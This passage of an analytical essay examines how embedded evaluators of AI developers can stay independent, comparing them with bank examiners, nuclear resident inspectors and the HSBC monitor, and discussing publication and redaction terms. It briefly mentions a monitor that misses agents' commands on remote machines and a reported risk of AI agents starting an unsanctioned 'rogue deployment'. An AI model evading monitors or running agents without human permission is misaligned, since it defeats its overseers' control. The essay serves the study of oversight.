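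OpenAI chose the four organisations in its November programme and, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody was forcing it to invite any. If they publish something damaging, OpenAI can choose four others for the next phase without giving a reason.

Selection can make evaluation more lenient even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer works with ten evaluators, five strict and five lenient, who all write exactly what they believe. Each year the developer renews nine-tenths of its agreements with the lenient evaluators and half of its agreements with the strict ones. After three rounds, it will on average have kept 3.6 lenient evaluators and 0.6 strict ones, so about 85 per cent of those left are lenient. Checking each evaluator for dishonesty would not reveal this shift, because they all still report what they believe.

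So far METR's history doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator five months after METR harshly criticised one of the company's risk reports, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face investigation. Both developers evidently saw some advantage in inviting an organisation that had criticised them, perhaps because praise from a known critic is more convincing. They might feel differently about an evaluator whose report prevented a launch.

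Scarcity also gives the few respected evaluators some bargaining power. If only three organisations can produce an assessment that investors and legislators believe, a developer needs to stay on good terms with at least one of them. The three could use this by refusing to replace one another when a developer drops one for an unwelcome finding. But a small group that decides together whom to work with would worry people such as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. According to The Straits Times, he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

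### Examiners inside the New York banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who are the best-known example of how daily contact can weaken oversight. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of America's largest banks and has long stationed examiners inside them. The banks don't pay these examiners' salaries or choose who they are.

After the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who were too deferential to the banks and afraid to contradict their own superiors. Managers pressed for consensus, which diluted the examiners' findings before the banks heard them. One employee told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the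 job. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards. She worked in its team at Goldman Sachs from late 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

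In one deal, Goldman would temporarily hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet new capital rules. The Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady", and the team prepared to question Goldman about it. At the meeting he asked about a term in the contract that seemed to require the Fed's approval, and Goldman's executives gave a reassuring answer. Afterwards one examiner worried that even his question had been a little strong, because the team didn't want to discourage Goldman from telling it about such things in future.

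That worry is understandable, and an embedded evaluator at an AI developer could often have it too. People who depend on others to volunteer information have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Each small concession brings more information, but the examiner may not notice that using it would end the good relationship.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Goldman said it did have such a policy. Segarra said that her superior pressed her to change the finding and that the Fed fired her for refusing. The New York Fed categorically rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired her entirely for her performance, not because she had raised concerns about a bank. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so the court never decided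 whose account of the firing was right.

Dudley told a Senate committee that November that his supervisors' job was more like a fire warden's than a police officer's. On that view, a polite meeting may be good supervision, because the aim is to get the bank to run itself safely rather than to catch it doing wrong. The recordings can't settle the question, because they come from one team at one bank, an employee in dispute with the Fed made them, and journalists chose the extracts. But two years before the Fed hired Segarra, Beim had described the same deference in a report the Fed itself commissioned.

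Much of the softening in both accounts happened inside the Fed. Examiners feared their own managers, who wanted a single agreed view. The same could happen at METR or Apollo without any pressure from a developer, if a senior colleague who values the relationship with the developer softens a junior colleague's blunt draft. A short note of the junior evaluator's disagreement in the final report would help, and so would a rule that the person who manages the relationship doesn't have the final say on the text.

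The New York Fed's examiners also had legal powers that embedded AI evaluators lack. They could demand documents, and the Fed could punish a bank. If Beim was right, those powers did little to stop examiners from deferring to banks, so giving AI evaluators similar powers wouldn't be enough to stop them from deferring to developers.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. The inspectors have offices at the plant, walk through it every working day, attend meetings and watch repairs. Federal rules require the owner to supply the office and give inspectors the same access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

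A nuclear plant's owner can't choose its NRC inspectors or have them removed for being difficult. The owner does pay for them indirectly, because the NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. But Congress sets that budget, and a critical report doesn't reduce the inspector's salary. Gujarat's central pool created the same separation by paying polluters' auditors from a source the polluters couldn't influence. METR's team also works in Anthropic's offices and uses its equipment, which would matter less if Anthropic had no right to withdraw either.

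To protect inspectors' objectivity, the NRC lets them stay at one plant for no more than seven years. It also bars them from owning shares in nuclear companies. The seven-year limit applies to every plant, so researchers have no American plants without it for comparison and can't easily measure how much capture it prevents.

Rotation removes inspectors who know the plant well. After years at a site, an inspector can tell a pump that has always sounded odd from one that has changed. If a newcomer needs a year to learn this, a learner holds the post for one year in seven under a seven-year limit, and one year in two under a two-year limit. Staggering the terms of two inspectors at each site reduces the problem, because one of them always knows the plant.

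Seven years is a long time if capture can set in within three weeks, so the limit may work mainly through the prospect of a successor. An inspector who has been letting a problem pass knows that a stranger will eventually walk round the plant and ask about it, which is a reason to write it down now, however friendly relations have become. Auditors in Gujarat had to give up a plant after three years and filed false reports anyway, which suggests that the prospect of a successor isn't enough on its own. Unlike resident inspectors, though, those auditors were looking for the next plant to hire them.

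Rotating the inspectors also leaves everyone above them in place. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had missed it. The previous autumn, the NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut by the end of December for an inspection, but officials at headquarters, who weren't subject to the seven-year limit, let the owner run the reactor until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

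METR could adapt the idea by replacing three of its six people at Anthropic each year, so that half the team always knew the company. Seven years would be far too long in an industry that replaces its models every few months. But each newcomer would be another person who knew Anthropic's secrets. METR had only about 35 employees when Barnes described its difficulty in hiring, so it would soon run out of people to send. It would also lose some of the trust that lets a close colleague, such as the pharmacist on a ward round, prevent mistakes.

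### METR's ties to Anthropic

Some critics doubt that METR can judge Anthropic impartially, because it has connections to people who work at the company or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, according to The Straits Times. METR's answer is that neither AI developers nor the executives who run them fund its work. That doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about investors and personal connections.

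The writer Kevin Bass makes the most elaborate version of the claim about investors. He alleges that wealth from Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supports METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that his organisation had not received the shares.

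METR's published list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without identifying their donors. Even if such a funding link existed, it would be a weaker incentive than a fee. A foundation would have to care about its Anthropic shares, guess how a METR review affected their value and make METR understand that its next grant depended on the review. METR could answer the question more directly by naming the pooled funds' largest donors and stating whether its rules cover major shareholders as well as employees.

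The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

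The accountants' standard would exclude one of the few organisations able to do the work if it were applied to METR as a whole. It is more practical when applied to individuals. METR could keep anyone with a close personal tie to an Anthropic employee off its Anthropic team and still send that person to OpenAI. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable judgement, but they can't tell by how much, and it doesn't make the original finding more forceful.

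A shared outlook is harder to exclude than a friendship. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and many people in AI safety have moved between developers and nonprofits. They may agree that the danger is great and also assume, without ever discussing it, that a particular company is the responsible one. The remedy is to include people from other fields, such as former nuclear inspectors, who know less about language models but won't find the company's habits normal.

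Evaluators may also hope for a job at a developer. Business Standard reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, so its staff can be well paid without joining a developer, though a developer can also offer shares that may become worth far more. Research on credit ratings is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts gave unusually favourable ratings to companies they later joined. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, which gives ambitious analysts a reason to be accurate.

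An AI developer might likewise prefer to hire the evaluator who found the worst hole in its monitoring. That would encourage evaluators to look for technical flaws, which a future employer would be glad to have fixed. It would do less to encourage them to report that the chief executive had misled the public, because an evaluator who reports that is unlikely to get an offer. Barring embedded evaluators from joining the company they assessed for a year or two would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make recruitment harder for organisations that are already short of people, unless they paid evaluators during the wait.

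## What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who discovers that a chief executive has misled the public can't make the company correct the record but, with the right to publish, can tell people with more power, such as customers who can cancel contracts and legislators who can issue subpoenas.

The prospect of publication alone can change a developer's decision. In a hypothetical case, fixing a flaw would cost a developer $3 million and save it $1 million in later costs, so it leaves the flaw alone. If a published finding would cost it another $10 million in lost business, the fix becomes worthwhile once the chance of publication exceeds 20 per cent. A developer that can block publication can reduce that chance to zero.

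The developer can also avoid the $10 million loss by keeping the evaluator from learning of the flaw. It could invite fewer evaluators, or have its staff answer only the exact question asked. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

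Evaluators can also get more data by pressing for it. The two nonprofits planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A company that expects evaluators to report missing records has a reason to find them, though OpenAI might have provided these anyway.

### Four kinds of publication terms

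Contracts between developers and evaluators can restrict publication in several ways. From the weakest position for the evaluator to the strongest, they are:

| Term | What the developer can do | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Publication veto | Stop the report altogether | Only what the developer approves |
| Broad redaction right | Remove any non-public information | The conclusions, with whatever evidence the developer leaves in |
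| Redaction within fixed categories | Remove only the kinds of information named in advance | Most of the evidence, if the categories are narrow |
| Redaction the evaluator may dispute | Remove information, but face a public objection | The remaining evidence and the evaluator's complaint |

Readers can judge a company's veto over publication only by the reports that are published, and a company is most likely to use the veto on a report that never is. In a particular case, though, a veto can do little harm. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the cuts, which included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a publication not meant as formal oversight.

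An ordinary confidentiality clause can give a developer a broad right to redact. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, it can redact almost any evidence.

Fixed categories limit this if both sides understand them the same way. "Customer data" is fairly clear, but "architecture" could mean the layout of a network or almost anything about how a model works. The right to dispute a redaction helps most in unclear cases. An evaluator could write that the developer had removed two pages on monitoring that, in the evaluator's view, contained nothing from the agreed categories. The pages would still be missing, but a journalist or legislator would know what to ask for.

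The contract therefore has to settle both what the developer may remove and what the evaluator may say about the removal. These terms can favor different parties. A developer with a broad redaction right might let the evaluator announce every cut, while one that may redact only three narrow categories might forbid any mention of the cuts.

On this scale, Anthropic's lowest tier is subject to a veto, while its middle and top tiers include the right to dispute redactions. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic says it can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic says it can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. CNA lists the categories that may be redacted as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

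Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. New evaluators might well misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But readers know least about these evaluators, and have little reason to trust a favourable report that the company approved. Since Anthropic decides when this period ends, a new evaluator also has a reason to be agreeable until then.

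Even generous publication terms cover only what the evaluator has seen and written about. METR (2025) checked the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and found them accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it left out much of the underlying evidence, and METR did not review whether that was appropriate. Strict rules on redaction could encourage developers to omit material in this way, since they would not have to justify leaving it out.

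### The negotiations of October 2026

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the talks.

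One of those people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. A week later, the company announced METR's terms. Anthropic told Reuters it was not accurate to say that it wanted significant control in "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that it did in some. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published.

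OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, which amounts to a broad redaction right, and to let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies' main fear was that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. Under one proposal, the company's employees would watch embedded teams at work, which would defeat the purpose of private interviews with staff. Another proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can apply only to individual evaluators.

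Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic changed its position. It may have needed METR's agreement to keep Amodei's promise credible, and by then a public letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings had more than 200 signatures. The talks may also have moved from an opening bid to a compromise. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the outcome, though neither company denied wanting some control.

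### Anthropic's redactions in November

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, had much weaker terms than those announced in October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's statement of these terms in German.

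METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic then removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts included a detailed description of the data METR had seen and METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. The cuts also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the speed-up, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

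METR disclosed the redactions at the start of the report and included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove, but METR said the table or another part of the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It acknowledged that the report did not make its evidence transparent, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

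Sam McCandlish, who was again Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to KSL, defended the cuts the same day. He said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently, but that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. In his statement in ETV Bharat, he said he thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off but was still considering the arguments on both sides.

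His argument about the roadmap is serious. If a rival learned which uses of AI had most accelerated Anthropic's research, it could copy them within weeks. But a company that cared only about profit would have the same reason to hide that information, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial advantage. An outside reader bound to secrecy could examine a sample of the cuts and report what proportion would have helped a rival develop dangerous models faster.

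The redactions also affected how much weight readers could give to METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case in private than it could show publicly. He may be right, but METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, so seeing it might have left readers less certain. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had proposed. A committee could then examine the evidence without Anthropic having to show it to competitors.

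METR could still publish its most damaging judgement, that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had held a veto, it could have blocked that statement. But readers took the judgement seriously largely because they already trusted METR. An unknown evaluator who reached the same conclusion but could not show the evidence would have been much easier to dismiss.

The redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because the October terms cover only the embedded team's work, but they do suggest what will make that promise hard to keep. Figures on training efficiency or computing power are neither customer data nor legally privileged, and only some of them would count as architecture details. If METR's embedded team wants to publish similar evidence, Anthropic will have to allow it, interpret "architecture" broadly or dispute the point in public. Anthropic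 could also avoid that choice by showing the team less information.

### Leaving without a trace

In another METR project, a company could keep its results out of the published report by withdrawing. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one very hard to stop.

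METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent all four companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required companies' approval for some of its reports. But a company could still leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of any of its information.

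A company that can leave a project silently can keep its results out of the report without readers knowing. If eight companies joined, four had serious problems and two of those four left, the report would cover six companies, two of them with serious problems. Readers would think a third of the companies had serious problems, when half did. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's project, but readers can't tell whether xAI is missing from the report because METR never asked it, because it refused, or because it joined and withdrew.

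The option can also soften what an evaluator writes about companies that stay, because a harsh private report might drive one of them out. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because it disclosed them.

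If METR named the companies that left, fewer might leave. The economist Paul Milgrom explained why in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). When people know that someone is withholding information, they assume the information is bad. A company with moderate problems would rather stay, because leaving would make readers suspect something worse. Each company that stays makes leaving look more suspicious, until only those with the worst results have nothing to lose by leaving.

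Some companies would probably refuse to join on those terms, which may be why METR didn't insist on them for a first attempt. As a compromise, METR could publish the number of companies that left but not their names. Readers could then allow for the missing results, although in such a small industry they might guess which companies had left. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

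### What banking shows about secrecy

Developers could argue that evaluators would learn more if they published nothing. American bank supervision is largely confidential. Federal rules treat an examination report as the regulator's property and forbid the bank to publish it, so a bank can't even advertise a good rating. One reason is that a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, causing a bank that might have recovered to fail. AI developers have no depositors, but publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw could similarly cause harm by helping attackers exploit it.

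Secrecy is also supposed to make bankers frank. In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington considered whether regulators could withhold examination material from a lawsuit. It reasoned that supervision depends on constant informal discussion between examiners and banks, and that both sides need to speak openly. The resulting legal protection covers examiners' opinions but not purely factual material. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in its November redactions, leaving in METR's opinions and removing many of the facts behind them.

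Secrecy hasn't always produced frankness. The New York Fed examiners whom Carmen Segarra recorded worried that a forceful question might discourage Goldman Sachs from telling them things, even though their work was confidential. Goldman could still fear action by the Fed itself. An AI developer has less to fear from an evaluator with no legal powers, so a promise of secrecy might draw more candour from it than from a bank.

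Secret findings can be easy to put off, even when the overseer has real powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, but depositors and shareholders didn't know about them until the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. Publishing the findings earlier might not have helped much, though, because the bank's public accounts already showed large losses on its bonds and most depositors took little notice until the final days.

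In 1989, Congress passed a law requiring regulators to publish formal enforcement orders against banks. *Observing Enforcement* (Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy, 2022) found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner after the change. Banks that received orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but they lost uninsured deposits, and those that failed did so faster. The same law also reorganised the regulation of savings banks during a crisis, so the effect of publication is hard to isolate.

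Regulators also began to rely more on signs of trouble that the public could see. An overseer who has to defend a decision publicly may favour problems that are easy to prove over those that matter most. METR made the same kind of choice, though a reasonable one, when it left out unflattering claims it couldn't solidly defend.

### The HSBC monitor's report

In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder money through it. American prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank reformed. An independent monitor, Michael Cherkasky, reported on its progress. He worked inside the bank for long periods, much as an embedded evaluator does, but his detailed reports went to prosecutors and regulators rather than the public.

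In April 2015 prosecutors gave the court a public summary of the HSBC monitor's latest report, which found that the bank was improving too slowly. The judge, John Gleeson, ordered them to file the full report. A customer with a mortgage complaint against HSBC then asked to see it, and in January 2016 Gleeson ordered its release with redactions. HSBC and the government appealed, arguing that publication would show criminals where the bank's controls were weak and make employees less willing to cooperate with the monitor.

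A federal appeals court in New York ruled in July 2017 that the report should stay sealed. The public has a right to see documents that help judges do their work, but the court held that this report wasn't one of them, because Gleeson had no authority to supervise how prosecutors carried out the agreement unless there was some sign of misconduct. The court therefore didn't test HSBC's claim that secrecy made employees more candid.

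The dispute continued under the Freedom of Information Act when BuzzFeed News requested a report by the monitor. The government relied on the exemption that keeps bank examinations secret. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington sent the case back to a lower court, which had not properly considered whether releasing a redacted version would cause foreseeable harm, because a general appeal to confidentiality was not enough to justify withholding it.

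The public never saw the monitor's full report on HSBC, but prosecutors did, and the bank couldn't safely ignore him because they could revive the charges. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017, and outsiders have had little way to judge whether that was right. An AI evaluator who agrees not to publish usually has no prosecutor to report to. Transluce's full findings will at least reach a committee that can delay a release, but if a confidential report goes only to the team responsible for the problem, neither the public nor anyone who could make the team act will see it.

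### How much candour publication can afford to lose

The software industry offers more direct evidence that publication makes companies act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a security flaw became public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Publication also alerted attackers to the flaw, so companies hurried partly because of the new danger rather than embarrassment. A finding that an AI developer has understated a risk creates no such danger, so the developer might respond more slowly.

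Even if publication makes companies act, evaluators who publish may learn less from staff. In an invented example, an evaluator working in secret learns of 20 problems from staff, and the developer fixes 40 per cent of them, or eight. If the prospect of publication raises that rate to 70 per cent but staff mention only 12 problems, the developer still fixes about eight. The result would be worse, however, if the problems staff stopped mentioning were the most serious.

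Nobody has measured either effect at an AI developer. McCandlish's statement in November supports the candour argument to some extent, since Anthropic showed METR unusually sensitive data under terms that let Anthropic remove anything. Anthropic might have shared less if METR had been free to publish all of it. But METR's embedded team now has both broader access and stronger publication rights, so a developer doesn't always demand more secrecy in return for more access.

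Delaying publication can preserve some candour while still pressing a company to fix the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspectors' criticisms of an American audit firm's quality controls become public only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months. An AI evaluator could make a developer the same offer for a gap in its monitoring, with a deadline of weeks rather than a year. A delay would suit a misleading risk report less well, because legislators and customers may rely on the report in the meantime.

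## How findings are tracked and enforced

A deadline for fixing a problem works only if somebody notices when it passes. American bank regulators therefore keep a formal record of each serious weakness an examiner finds at a bank, and they leave it open until an examiner agrees that the bank has corrected the problem.

### From an examiner's finding to a closed file

The Federal Reserve's examiners have two grades of formal finding. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a weakness that the bank must correct within a reasonable time. A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is more urgent. It may threaten the bank's safety, involve a serious breach of the law, or repeat a criticism that the bank has neglected. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, guidance that dates from 2013, sets out what happens next:

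1. Examiners put the finding in a written report to the bank's board or one of its senior committees, in standard wording that begins by naming who "is required to" act.
2. They set a deadline. A plan that runs beyond one examination cycle needs interim targets.
3. The board replies in writing, explaining what the bank has done or will do, and by when.
4. Examiners check the correction. They may rely on the bank's internal auditors if those auditors are effective, but must read their working papers.
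5. Examiners record why they are closing the finding and write to the bank with the results.
6. If the correction falls short, examiners can turn an MRA into an MRIA or consult the Fed's enforcement staff.

A bank's board is accountable for correcting a problem, but managers carry out the correction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long had its examiners record who at the bank is responsible for each correction.

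The OCC also labels the status of each problem. In its system for violations of law, described in ABA Banking Journal (2017), a violation is "past due" if the bank has done too little to correct it, and "pending validation" if examiners need more time to check the correction. A violation that occurs again within five years is a "repeat". One that the bank's own staff reported is "self-identified", which gives managers some credit for reporting it.

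An AI developer could keep similar records. Take the earlier example of a monitor that doesn't read commands that agents run on remote machines, so that 14 of 40 planted attacks got through. An invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | Immediate, because agents use these machines every day |
| Owner | Head of the logging team |
| Deadline | Day 14 |
| Written response, day 3 | Accepted; the team will add the missing commands |
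| Owner's report, day 12 | Work finished |
| Evaluators' check, day 14 | 2 of 40 new attacks got through |
| Status | Open; goes to the board's safety committee on day 21 |

A company that took the owner's word would have closed this finding on day 12. The evaluators use new attacks in case the team has fixed only the original 40.

Catching all 40 attacks would still leave some doubt. A monitor that misses a proportion p of attacks has a (1 − p)^40 chance of catching all 40, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 7 per cent. The test can therefore rule out a large gap but not a small one. The two sides should agree beforehand what result would close the finding, or they will argue about it when the launch is near.

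### Banks that get more attention

Regulators spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison of banks that get more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem.

The Fed has twelve districts, and the Reserve Bank in each one supervises the banks there. A bank that is among the largest in one district would rank much lower in some others. Hirtle and her colleagues used records of how supervisors spent their time to show that the top-ranked banks in a district got more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. They then compared those banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

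The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

The study can't show that keeping a list of findings caused the last result, because supervisors' time includes informal conversations as well as formal findings. A district's leading banks may also differ from the banks they were matched with in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The examiners had legal powers at every bank in the study, so an evaluator who spends just as long at an AI developer without those powers may achieve less.

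### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when regulators closed it on 10 March 2023, about three times the average at comparable banks. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion, and it had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which would lose value if interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the day before it closed.

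That April, the Fed published an internal review of what had gone wrong, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Examiners had already issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, and three more in May 2022 on weak oversight by the board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating, which restricted its expansion.

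In 2020 and 2021, examiners also noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022, four months before the collapse. In August 2022 they had begun preparing an informal enforcement agreement, the next step up from a finding, and they were still working on it when the bank failed about seven months later. A delay of that length would be longer than Transluce's pilot and Apollo's assignment at OpenAI combined.

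The review found several reasons for the delays. In 2021, the bank's growth moved it to the part of the Fed that supervises larger banks. The new team had to get to know the bank and inherited ratings that described it as well managed. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. The reviewers thought supervisors had spent too long collecting evidence and seeking consensus.

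The bank's managers were also at fault. In April 2022, they changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which made its interest rate risk look smaller without reducing it. An examiner who checked only whether the reported figure had improved might have accepted the change as a correction.

The number of open findings is hard to interpret. Over a long period, the average number open equals the number of new findings each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. One company with 30 open findings might receive ten a month and close each in an average of three months, while another with the same total might receive two a month and take fifteen months. The first company is examined closely and responds quickly, while the second is slow. Outsiders would learn more from the age of the oldest serious finding than from the total.

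### The higher threshold of 2026

American regulators have since made it harder to issue a formal finding. Under a joint rule by the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), examiners may issue an MRA only if a bank has broken a banking law, or has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to do so. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

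Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them and doesn't have to show them to its board. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026.

Escalation is harder still, because the OCC and FDIC can take enforcement action over an "unsafe or unsound practice" only if they show that it has caused material financial harm or is likely to if it continues. Failing to correct a matter requiring attention (MRA) doesn't by itself meet that standard, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

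The Fed didn't join the rule, as Consumer Finance Monitor notes, but it is changing its own standard. Community Banking Connections' *DC Updates* reports that Fed examiners can no longer word findings vaguely but can now make non-binding observations. In 2013 the Fed had told examiners to stop using observations as a separate category, so that boards would concentrate on the problems they had to fix.

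Silicon Valley Bank's failure can support either side of this argument. Examiners issued findings about its governance and internal audit well before they issued one about the interest rate risk that contributed to the failure, so a shorter list limited to financial dangers might have focused everyone's attention on those dangers. But Barr's reviewers thought the demand for more proof had slowed examiners down, and the new rule requires examiners to connect each finding to financial harm unless the bank has broken a law. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

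Expected harm would be a poor test of which findings an AI developer must act on. In May 2026 METR objected to the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, even though it agreed that the risk from the model was very low. Under that test, Anthropic would not have had to act on the objection and could have used the same survey to judge a more dangerous model.

The number of open findings can also fall without any bank correcting anything. The FDIC is abolishing two older types of finding and will either convert each outstanding one into an MRA or close it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC began reviewing its own outstanding MRAs in February. An AI developer that published its closed findings would need to separate those it had fixed from those an evaluator had withdrawn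 or a new definition had excluded.

Regulators keep some strong penalties for banks that don't improve. The OCC could limit such a bank's growth or make it sell businesses under a policy in its 2023 manual, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Updated OCC manual addresses actions against banks with ‘persistent weaknesses’* (2023). The OCC replaced that manual in August 2026. The new one allows it to take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that wouldn't bring the same response at a small one (OCC, 2026). At an AI developer, the equivalent of a growth limit would be a ban on starting a larger training run until the company had dealt with its overdue findings.

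### An auditor without powers

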